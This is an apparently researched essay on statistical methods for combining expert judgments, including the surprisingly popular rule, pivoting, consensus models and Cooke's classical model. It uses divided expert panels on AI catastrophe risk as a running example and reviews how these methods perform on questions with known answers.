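The proof assumes that all respondents share one model of how the evidence arises. As with the truth serum, they start from the same prior and their evidence is conditionally independent. They know how common each piece of evidence would be in each world and differ only in the evidence they saw. The proof also assumes that they reason by Bayes' rule, but the method still works if they predict the vote only for the world they think more likely. People who find the prediction too hard and write 50% move the result towards the majority's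 answer.

The theorem also guarantees only the best answer given the respondents' evidence, which may be misleading. Prelec and colleagues therefore suggest asking, for example, whether something is more likely than not "given current evidence".

With more than two possible answers, several can be more common than predicted. The rule then scores each answer *k* as

score of *k* = *v*ₖ × Σᵢ (*p*ₖᵢ / *p*ᵢₖ)

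where *v*ₖ is the share who chose *k*, *p*ₖᵢ is the share that supporters of *k* predict for answer *i*, and *p*ᵢₖ is the share that supporters of *i* predict for *k*. For a yes-or-no question this simplifies to comparing two products. Each side's score is its size times the share of opposing votes its members expect. In the Philadelphia model, the "no" side scores 0.33 × 71% = 24% and the "yes" side 0.67 × 14% = 10%. A minority can therefore win if its members know they are a minority and the majority is unaware that anyone disagrees.

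### A full statistical model

The rule picks an answer but does not give its probability, and it ignores random errors in people's predictions. John McCoy and Drazen Prelec address both problems with their possible worlds model in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*. For each question, the model assumes that respondents share a starting probability for each answer, that one answer is true, and that the chance of receiving each piece of evidence depends on which answer is true. Respondents vote for the answer they think more likely, with occasional slips, and predict the other votes by Bayes' rule, with some random error. The analyst then finds combinations of these unknowns that could plausibly have produced the actual votes and predictions, and uses them to calculate each answer's probability.

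The model assumes only that evidence for an answer is more common when that answer is right, so most people may still receive evidence for the wrong answer. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first, and 80% of people see evidence for "yes" if "yes" is right and 70% if "no" is right. Most people vote "yes" in either case. If "no" is right, 70% vote "yes", while "yes" voters predict that 75% will and "no" voters predict 74%. The only sign that the majority is wrong is then a gap of about five points between the predicted and actual votes, which noise in the predictions could hide.

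When the same people answer several questions, the model also estimates each person's expertise, a number *I* between 0 and 1. If an ordinary respondent has a probability *p* of receiving the right evidence, someone with expertise *I* has a probability *p* + *I*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.4, an expertise of 0.5 raises the chance to 0.7. Across 220 respondents in seven studies, estimated expertise correlated at 0.79 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.74 for the competence estimates of a cultural consensus model.

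McCoy and Prelec do not allow negative expertise. If they did, their model could treat a small group that is right on every question as people who always receive the wrong evidence, and give the majority's answers instead. An answer key and its reverse fit the votes equally well because of the same ambiguity.

The model's ability to overrule a majority comes mostly from people's predictions of one another's answers. When McCoy and Prelec removed these predictions, the model's probabilities had a median correlation of 0.995 with the vote shares. Adding people's confidence in their own answers made little difference.

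They acknowledge that people do not know the starting probabilities exactly and do not all agree on them. One remedy would be to let people who received different evidence start from different probabilities. The analyst would then also have to assume what each group believes about the other's starting point, which is hard to do for two camps.

### Pivoting away from shared information

When experts estimate a quantity or a probability, organisers can also ask each of them to predict the average estimate. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, use the difference between the two answers to separate what everybody knows from what only some people know. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, explains their model with two kinds of respondent: "laypeople", who have only the shared information, and "mavens", who also have private evidence.

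Suppose the shared information points to 10 and the true value is 20. Half of a large group are laypeople, who answer 10 and expect everyone else to do the same. The other half are mavens, whose private evidence averages 20. They give it half the weight, so they answer 15 on average and predict a group average of 11.25. The mean of all the answers is 12.5 and the mean prediction is 10.6. If *f* is the mean answer, *g* is the mean prediction, *p* is the share of mavens and *w* is the weight they give their own evidence, the best estimate is

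*f* + (*f* − *g*) / (*pw*)

In this example, the formula gives 12.5 + 1.875/0.25 = 20, the true value. The mean is too low because it counts the shared information once for every person, and the formula moves the estimate away from that information.

Organisers rarely know *p* or *w*. Palley and Soll therefore propose a "minimal pivot" of 2*f* − *g*, the smallest correction the formula allows, which gives 14.4 in this example. Rilling prefers a "neutral pivot" of 3*f* − 2*g*, which gives 16.25. He proves that, for large groups that fit the model, this is the largest fixed correction that never has a higher expected squared error than the mean. The proof does not cover cases where all the better-informed people have the same private evidence, which may be true of the members of a camp.

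Pivoting is also awkward for small risks. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, the minimal pivot tended to help most when a coin's true chance of heads was close to 50%, and less when it was close to 0 or 100%. Suppose seven experts answer 20% and fifteen answer 0.12%, so the mean is 6.4%. If the experts predict, on average, that the mean will be 10%, the neutral pivot is −0.7%. Rilling replaces such results with the nearest valid value, which would make the risk of catastrophe zero, although all 22 experts put it above zero.

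### Hidden experts

Predictions can also show whose answers deserve more weight. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) weights each forecaster by the distance between their own forecast and their prediction of the average forecast. Someone who says 70% and expects an average of 50% gets four times the weight of someone who says 55% and expects 50%. If everyone started from the same prior, a large distance means the person has seen evidence that moved them far from it.

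*Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) modifies the surprisingly popular rule to account for confidence. The original rule gives equal weight to the votes of someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 99% sure. The modified version should always give more weight to people with more informative private evidence.

Methods that use experts' predictions of one another treat an unusual opinion as a sign of private evidence if the person knows that it is unusual. That makes sense when everyone shares a prior. But an expert who reads the same papers as everyone else and starts from a different view of technology also gives an unusual forecast and knows it, so these methods would give that expert a large weight too.

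### The same votes, two verdicts

Suppose a panel is asked whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 5%. The 40% who say "yes" predict, on average, that 60% of the panel will say "yes". If the 60% who say "no" predict 15% on average, the panel's average prediction is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 15% = 33%. "Yes" is more common than predicted, so it wins. If the "no" camp instead predicts 35%, the average is 45% and "no" wins.

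The two panels have the same opinions about AI, for the same reasons, and differ only in what the sceptics believe about their colleagues. The verdict changes when the sceptics' prediction passes 26.7%, which could happen if they read a survey of AI researchers. A survey that corrected only their picture of the field would make the rule select their answer, even though the survey contained no evidence about the danger.

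Neither version of the panel fits the theorem. In Prelec and colleagues' model, no ideal respondent overestimates the vote for the right answer, so all the errors lie on the same side of the actual share. Here the alarmed camp expects more than 40% to say "yes" and the sceptical camp expects less. Individual predictions are noisy, but when two large camps' average predictions fall one well above the actual share and the other well below it, the organisers have good reason to think that the camps do not share a model.

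A panel can pass this check and still give the wrong answer. Suppose 40% of the experts are alarmed, and the alarmed camp predicts 60% while the sceptics predict 45%. Both predictions are too high, as the theorem requires if "no" is right. But both camps would also overestimate the share of alarmed experts if those experts got most of the press coverage.

The methods for probabilities have the same problem. The table shows their results for 11 experts who say 20% and 11 who say 0.12%. The alarmed camp always predicts that the experts' average will be 12%, while the sceptics predict either 4% or 11%.

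| Method | Sceptics predict 4% | Sceptics predict 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Minimal pivot | 12.1% | 8.6% |
| Neutral pivot | 14.2% | 7.2% |
| Weighting by distance from prediction | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Surprising overshoot | 20% | 0.12% |

The last row shows a method by Peker (2023) that Rilling describes. It counts the people whose prediction of the average forecast is too high, and the more there are, the lower the forecast it picks as its answer. In a panel with two camps, that answer is always one camp's figure or the other's. If one sceptic raises their prediction of the average from 4% to 11%, the result falls from 20% to 0.12%.

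Experts could also change the verdict deliberately. In the panel where the sceptics predict 35%, the alarmed camp could make "yes" win by predicting 45% instead of 60%, which lowers the average prediction to 39%. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people according to their truth serum scores, which depend partly on the accuracy of their predictions. Payment may do little to deter someone who believes that the panel's verdict could help prevent a catastrophe.

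### Private knowledge or isolation?

The people who knew that Philadelphia was not the capital also understood why others would think it was. In the simplified model, they predict that 71% will say "yes", close to the actual 67%, while the majority predicts 86%. An isolated minority instead overestimates its own numbers, as the alarmed camp did when it expected 60% and got 40%. Accurate predictions of others' answers might therefore help distinguish informed people from isolated ones. Schroeder (2025) proposes using them as a sign of people's accuracy when the truth is unknown.

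On a question about state capitals, people's predictions of one another's answers can show that the majority is wrong because one fact explains both the right answer and the popular mistake. On AI risk, knowing what colleagues think depends more on conferences, surveys and social media than on understanding the risk. A journalist who interviews researchers all year might predict their answers almost perfectly but know less about AI than any of them.

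A better test is to share what the minority knows. If somebody mentions Harrisburg, most of the people who said "Philadelphia" will probably change their answer. Field found that experts less familiar with AI safety tended to be less concerned, as we would expect if the alarmed minority knew something the others did not. But if the camps had differed only in the evidence they had seen, his short texts and the eight weeks of joint work in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* should have changed opinions substantially, and neither did.

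But some knowledge cannot be shared. Employees of an AI company may have seen confidential tests of an unreleased model. If outsiders know roughly what such tests could find and how each result would change the employees' votes, this is close to the Philadelphia model. The surprisingly popular rule seems more promising for a narrow question about what those tests found than for one about catastrophe by 2100, where the employees also have rival views of the future.

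### When everyone knows about the dispute

Some AI researchers have already predicted one another's views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) reports a survey of specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Its main results come from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements and predicted what share of the others would agree, in bands of 20 percentage points.

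On artificial general intelligence, the predictions were close to the actual split. In the survey, 58% agreed that it should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% that recent work was a significant step towards it. On whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some sense, 51% said yes and the average prediction was 49%. The rule would pick "yes" by two points, though each prediction was only the midpoint of a 20-point band. Even when the organisers ask for exact figures, the predictions can differ too little from the actual answers to be of much use. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the experts' median estimate of the chance that computers with subjective experience will exist by 2040 was 35%, and on average they had predicted a median of 33.2%.

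People predicted less well on questions where one side was much louder. On average, they expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Michael and colleagues think the popular discussion of large models did not reflect what most researchers believed. They suggest a similar explanation for the error on anonymous authorship rules, which people argued about intensely on Twitter. Respondents expected 51% to support the rules, and 63% did. People also judged their own accuracy poorly. Those "completely confident" in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those only "slightly confident".

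The same survey shows how such errors can affect the rule's answer. Half the respondents agreed that representations of language based on linguistic theory would be necessary to solve some important problems in the field. The average prediction of that share was at least 12 percentage points lower, so "yes" was the surprisingly popular answer. Since then, language models built without such representations have come to be used for much of the field's practical work. The statement could still turn out to be true of some problem, but the low predictions in 2022 are easier to explain by those who disagreed being more vocal than by those who agreed having private knowledge.

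## Where the answers are known, do these methods beat averaging?

Questions with checkable answers show how often such mistakes happen. Researchers have compared these methods with plain averages or majority votes on 490 questions of knowledge and judgment, about a thousand sports games and election races, several hundred tournament forecasts, and about 30,000 labels for images and texts. The elaborate methods do clearly better in some settings, slightly better in others, and sometimes worse.

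### When the majority is often wrong

The surprisingly popular rule did best in the paper that introduced it. Prelec and colleagues ran seven studies of 20 to 51 people each. In three, participants judged whether each state's largest city is its capital, and in one they answered 80 general-knowledge questions. In another, dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and in the last two, art professionals and students priced 90 artworks.

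Over all 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019), which later reused the data, reports that the majority was right on 58% to 76% of the questions, depending on the study, or about 67% overall. The rule therefore raised accuracy to roughly 74%.

The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. It had few chances to overturn the majority in the general-knowledge study, because the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. State capitals suit the rule much better because many of those questions work like the one about Philadelphia.

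In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec compared three models on the same data. When applied to each question separately, their own possible worlds model made 27% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 210 questions for which people had stated their confidence, it made 20% fewer errors than the mean of their probabilities. Its answers did not differ significantly from those of the simple rule, but its probabilities had better Brier scores in every study.

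A Bayesian version of the cultural consensus model, which uses only the votes, did about as well except on one set of state capitals. The cognitive hierarchy model, which treats each person's probability as a distorted and noisy reading of one true probability, chose nearly the same answers as the mean. Its estimates of who knew more had a correlation of only 0.29 with people's actual accuracy, compared with 0.70 for the consensus model and 0.78 for the possible worlds model for the same people.

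The consensus model's success depended on the wording of the questions. Every state-capital statement had the form "this city is the capital", and the model can learn that people who don't know tend to say "true". Someone who knows the answer half the time and otherwise says "true" nine times out of ten will say "true" to 95% of the true statements and 45% of the false ones. A "true" from that person multiplies the odds that the statement is true by 2.1, and a "false" divides those odds by 11. Two such people who say "false" therefore outweigh six who say "true".

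McCoy and Prelec then reversed half the statements in each study, swapping "true" and "false" in the votes and in the correct answers. People's knowledge had not changed, but their guesses now leaned towards "true" on one half of the questions and "false" on the other, which a single guessing rate per person cannot capture. In four of the seven studies, the consensus model's answers became about as good as chance, while the other two models' results barely changed. An analyst who fits a consensus model to a survey should therefore check whether it reaches the same conclusions when some statements are reversed.

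### Predicting games and elections

The rule's advantage is much smaller for events that have not happened yet. In a 2018 paper, Lee, Danileiko and Vi reported that the rule had correctly predicted 174 of the 256 games in a season of American football, slightly more than a majority vote of the same people, when they used only online participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about the sport. Their *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* fixed a coding error and lowered the figure to 170, slightly below the majority's.

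A tiny difference can decide which team the rule picks. In one of their examples, participants expected 20% of the group to pick the Cleveland Browns over the Pittsburgh Steelers, and 22% did, so the rule chose the Browns, but the Steelers won.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three larger tests, with plans published in advance, for *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* They asked students about football, online workers about the 2018 US elections, and members of internet forums (plus a few students) about basketball. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site that used statistical models.

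| Events | Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| 216 football games | Best on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races | All | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| 110 election races | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| 110 election races | Best on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
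| 465 basketball games | All, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Across the three full groups, the rule got two more of the 791 predictions right than the majority did. If we use only the quiz's best performers for football and the elections, along with all the basketball forecasters, it got 12.5 more right, counting ties as half. That is 4.6% fewer errors, compared with 21.3% fewer in the original studies. Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the rule works best with people who know the subject. This is plausible, but the gains are small enough that they could be luck, and the election forecasters who only thought they were experts did much worse with the rule.

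A study with few questions can also miss a real advantage. When Prelec and colleagues simulated studies with 50 questions and 30 respondents who reason exactly as their theory assumes, the rule beat the majority by a statistically significant margin in only 40% of the studies. So these results do not rule out a modest benefit. But there is good reason to expect less from the rule on games than on state capitals, because someone who picks an underdog usually knows that most people will pick the favourite, whether or not they know anything special about the teams.

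### Picking forecasters by how well they fit the others

Researchers devised peer-prediction scores to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Wang and colleagues instead used five such scores to look for the better forecasters. Each score measures in a different way how well a person's forecasts fit other people's across many questions. For each question, they then averaged only the top scorers' forecasts, using a tenth of all participants or ten people, whichever was more.

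They tested this on 14 datasets. Seven came from two forecasting tournaments, with 87 to 3,086 people and 72 to 122 questions each. The other seven came from the studies by Prelec and colleagues. The original comparison and McCoy and Prelec's use the same 490 questions from those studies, so the three comparisons are not independent evidence.

Averaged over the 14 datasets, the selected forecasters had a Brier score of 0.22 to 0.23, compared with 0.29 for the plain mean of everyone's forecasts. Lower scores are better, and the ranges cover the five peer-prediction scores. Wang and colleagues double the usual Brier score, so a person who always says 50% scores 0.5. The next table averages their results separately for the tournaments and the other studies.

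| Method | Seven tournament datasets | Seven knowledge datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of everyone | 0.169 | 0.410 |
| Average log odds of everyone, doubled | 0.108 | 0.526 |
| Latent-class model | 0.178 | 0.452 |
| Minimal pivot | – | 0.423 |
| Mean of selected people | 0.115–0.123 | 0.321–0.344 |
| Average log odds of selected people, doubled | 0.101–0.112 | 0.375–0.422 |

On the tournament questions, nearly all the improvement over the plain mean was possible without identifying the better forecasters. The plain mean was too close to 50%, and doubling the average log odds corrected this. Doubling did slightly better than averaging only the forecasters selected as better, and combining the two methods added little.

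On the knowledge questions, doubling the log odds gave worse scores than always answering 50%, because it pushed many wrong averages further in the wrong direction. Selecting people helped on these questions, but most of the improvement came from two of the three state-capital studies, where the score fell from 0.347 to between 0.107 and 0.126. On one of the two sets of art prices, the selected people did worse than the whole group on every score the researchers used.

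The latent-class model was the most erratic. It answered every question in one state-capital study correctly with full confidence, but it scored 0.841 on general knowledge, far worse than the 0.5 you get by always answering 50%. The minimal pivot, which uses people's predictions of the average forecast, beat the mean on state capitals but did worse on skin lesions and both sets of art prices.

Selection also needs many answers from each person. It helped less in the tournament where people answered 28 to 37 questions on average than in the one where they answered 40 to 62. In one dataset from the first tournament, all five scores picked groups whose mean forecast was slightly worse than the mean of everyone's forecasts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shortage of answers explains this, although the two tournaments probably differ in other ways too.

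### Labels from online workers

Researchers have tested Dawid–Skene models mostly on labels that online workers give to images and texts. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, compared majority voting with nine published methods and their own on 19 such datasets. The workers had judged, for example, the mood of tweets, the genre of music clips and whether a photo contained a duck.

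Across 19 datasets, majority voting was right on 82.0% of the items on average and the Dawid–Skene model on 83.1%, a gap that could easily be chance. The nine published methods ranged from 80.5% to 83.5%, and two of them did worse than majority voting. Only one, which estimates a single ability for each worker and a difficulty for each item, beat majority voting at the 5% significance level. Li and colleagues' own method, which also gives each worker a single number, reached 83.5% and passed a stricter test.

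The Dawid–Skene model has trouble with the music clips because there are too few labels to estimate each worker's error rates reliably. The 44 workers sorted the clips into ten genres, so each worker's error table has 90 unknown rates, but the average worker supplied only 67 labels. The model did well on datasets where workers treated the categories very differently, such as the bird photos, and badly where labels were sparse or some categories were rare.

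Earlier studies often found larger gains because they used three or fewer labels per item, or unreliable workers. Li and colleagues argue that in practice organisers usually collect at least five labels per item and screen workers, which makes a majority vote hard to beat. A panel of chosen experts who all answer the same questions is closer to these conditions.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

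Weights that reflect skill would always help if we knew the skill exactly. We have to estimate it, however, and the errors in the estimates can cost more than the weights gain. Suppose two experts make independent, unbiased errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the first expert has weight *w* and the other has weight 1 − *w*, the variance of their combined answer is

*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² = *V* + (*w* − *w*\*)² (σ₁² + σ₂²)

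Here *w*\* = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²) is the best weight and *V* is the variance it achieves. The last term is the variance added by using any other weight. If the variances are 1 and 1.5, the best weight is 0.6 and *V* is 0.6. Equal weights give a variance of 0.625, so knowing the experts' skill perfectly would reduce the expected squared error by only 4%.

Now suppose the organisers estimate the two variances from the experts' errors on *n* questions whose answers are known. Each estimate is typically off by a proportion of about √(2/*n*), which makes the estimated weight wrong by about 2*w*\*(1 − *w*\*)/√*n*. With ten questions, that error is 0.15, larger than the 0.1 error from using equal weights. The table shows roughly how many questions are needed for estimated weights to do better than equal ones.

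| Variance of the weaker expert (stronger = 1) | Most that weighting could gain | Questions needed to beat equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8% | 120 |
| 1.5 | 4% | 23 |
| 2 | 11% | 7 |

Weighting people by skill gains little when their skills are similar, and even that small gain takes a lot of data. It is more promising when some people are much better than others, as with questions about state capitals, where a few people know nearly all the answers and the rest are guessing. These figures also assume that the organisers know the right answers. A consensus model has to infer both the answers and people's skills from the same votes, so its estimates are usually less precise.

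Shared errors make the weights even less stable. For the two experts with variances 1 and 1.5, the best weight for the stronger expert is 70% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 96% if it is 0.8, and 135% if it is 0.9. A weight of 135% means subtracting about a third of the weaker expert's answer. Organisers with a few dozen questions cannot reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.9, and with 20 experts they would have 190 correlations to estimate.

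A sensible compromise is to start from equal weights and move away from them only as evidence accumulates. In Li and colleagues' method, a worker's weight is (*a* + number of labels)/(*b* + estimated errors), so everyone in effect starts with *a* imaginary labels, of which *b* are wrong. If *a* is 15 and *b* is 3, a worker who gets all four labels right has a weight of 6.3, and one who gets two of four wrong has a weight of 3.8. Without the imaginary labels, the weights would be infinite and 2. Accuracy rose steeply as the researchers increased *a* to about ten, and changed little near the best value.

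### When people are good at one thing only

Giving each person a single weight also fails if people are expert on only some questions. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the Dawid–Skene model with majority voting in two constructed cases. In one, most workers are guessing, and the model beats the vote because it finds the few experts. In the other, the model gives most of the weight to workers who are experts on only one type of item, so it mislabels the other type and does worse than the vote.

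The same thing could happen on a panel that answers 90 questions about the next two years and ten about 2050. Suppose two panellists are right on 95% of the near-term questions but are only guessing about 2050, while three others are right on 70% of both. Overall accuracy is 90.5% for the two and 70% for the three, which gives them weights of 2.25 and 0.85. Whenever the two agree about 2050, they outvote the three. The weighted vote is right on 64% of the 2050 questions, compared with 72% for a simple majority.

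Theory offers little help with more complicated patterns. *Reducing Crowdsourcing to Graphon Estimation, Statistically* (2017) observes that earlier proofs that an algorithm beats majority voting all relied on models that limit the expected answers to a single factor. Two camps with different answer keys produce two factors, so those proofs do not apply to a divided panel.

### Panels of AI models

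Researchers now also use these methods to combine answers from several AI models, which share much of their training data and tend to make the same mistakes. In Kohli's 2026 test with nine AI judges, the Dawid–Skene model was slightly less accurate than a majority vote.

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied cultural consensus theory to ten language models' answers to the World Values Survey, with six prompts per model. They compared the models' answer key with the key inferred from people in ten countries. On religious values, the two keys matched on every item in the five more ethnically mixed countries and on 80% of items in the others. On views about science and technology, they matched on only 36% and 48% of items, respectively, although the models agreed with one another more closely than people did.

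The answer key in this test records human opinions, so the comparison doesn't measure accuracy about the world. It does show that a consensus model can find a strong consensus among AI systems that differs from the consensus of the people they are supposed to represent.

### No lasting camps and few rare events

The evidence comes almost entirely from tests on general knowledge, labels, art prices, medical images and short-term forecasts. None of these tests used a panel chosen because it was split into camps with rival views of the future. Gürkan and Suchow scored their model only on how well it predicted other ratings by the same people, so we can't tell from their results whether fitting several answer keys brings an answer closer to the truth.

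Among the questions with known answers, those about state capitals most resemble a divided panel. People who don't know the capitals repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, and an informed minority contradicts them each time. Four of the eight groups of respondents that McCoy and Prelec checked failed the eigenvalue test for a single answer key, but the consensus model still did well on them. The capitals questions differ from a dispute between expert camps, however, because the minority knew a fact that anyone could look up and the majority had no theory to defend.

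These datasets also contain few rare events. Half of the skin lesions were malignant, half of the general-knowledge statements were false, and a third of the artworks cost more than $30,000. A method that does well on such questions may still be badly wrong about probabilities near 1%. If the right probability for a class of events were 1.7%, the geometric figure for the evenly split panel of 22, then 100 comparable questions would still produce no events 18% of the time. Reducing that chance to 3% would take about 200 questions, and the largest tournament dataset had 122 across all subjects.

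## Do track records show which experts to trust on AI?

Experts' accuracy on other questions might show which camp of a divided panel is right, though the panel's answers alone cannot. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology and his colleagues developed the classical model, a way to use such track records. Experts answer seed questions from their own field, and the analyst gives more weight to those who do well. Agencies have since applied the method to nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

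### From seed questions to weights

For each seed question, the expert states three values. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. These values divide the scale into four bins. Over many questions, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should land in the four bins. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the measure of mismatch as

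*T* = 2*N* × Σₖ *s*ₖ log(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s*ₖ is the share of true values that landed in bin *k*, and *p*ₖ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated chances are right would get a *T* at least this large by luck.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also includes an information score, which is higher for narrow ranges. The information score for a question is Σₖ *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ), where *r*ₖ is the width of bin *k* as a share of the plausible range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration score and the average information score, and experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight.

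Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, each with a plausible range of 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three values for every question.

| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| The three values | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| *T* | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
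| Product | 0.19 | 0.0021 |

The bold expert is five times as informative, but the cautious one gets 99% of the weight. If the cautious expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and the bold one puts it at 20%, the weighted average is 0.34%, compared with a plain mean of 10.1%. This weighting is sensible if people who are overconfident about the seed questions are also overconfident about AI catastrophe, but it is a serious mistake if the two kinds of overconfidence are unrelated.

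### What the weights gain

Many experts do badly on seed questions. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. The differences between experts also seem to last. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels did not reproduce the variation in performance of the real ones, so luck cannot explain why some members did better than others.

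It is harder to show that the weights help on new questions. In an older set of 45 studies, the classical model's weights beat equal weights 44 times. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes this result because the analysts judged the combined answers with the same formula and seed questions they had used to set the weights.

Later studies fixed the second problem by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and scoring the combined answer on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies in one early test, while a later test on 40 studies found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke's own analysis used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights, and performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies.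 Cooke and colleagues extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weights did better in 42.

Performance weights scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges. On held-out questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, so the equally weighted answer was slightly better calibrated but less informative. These tests still score the answers with the model's own formula.

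Prediction error is a more neutral measure. Cooke and colleagues found that the simplest method, averaging the experts' medians, typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted combination of the experts' full distributions. Most of the gain therefore came from using full distributions. Weighting by performance reduced the error by only about another 11%, apparently on the same questions that set the weights.

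Combining experts' full distributions is especially important when the experts are divided into camps. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which contradicts both experts. Averaging the distributions keeps some probability in both ranges. Cooke (2026) adds in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that errors in experts' single-number forecasts are so often extreme that the average may not approach a stable value as the number of forecasts grows.

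### Seeds that move together

Such studies commonly use only ten seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments.

The effective number can be smaller still, because the answers to seed questions often share a cause. If experts estimate economic growth in ten countries and a worldwide recession follows, an expert who gave reasonable ranges may miss on all ten. The classical model treats these as ten independent failures. In Calleo's simulations, the model rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies from the social sciences, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at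 least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

An expert's errors on seed questions about AI tend to be correlated. Scores on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, for example, all depend on how fast the leading models improve, so an expert who misjudges that speed will be wrong about most of them.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were known. These 38 questions covered AI, climate technology and weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

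On AI, however, the experts did clearly better. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
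| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view by 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than most people expected. If they count as a single surprise, they multiply the odds by only two to four.

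The superforecasters did better on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than was, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which turned out to be right about AI and wrong about climate technology. Someone who had picked a group to trust based on the climate questions would have picked the wrong one for AI.

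The typical participant did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

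The organisers also hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well have different views on the long-run risks. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the risks by 2100, so weighting participants by their accuracy so far would barely change the tournament's long-run estimates.

This doesn't prove that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated. With so few questions, luck accounts for much of each person's score, which makes any real correlation look weaker. If skill explained a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.15. But even if there is a real correlation, organisers can only weight people by these noisy scores.

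### Eighteen months of underestimates

Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser extent. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

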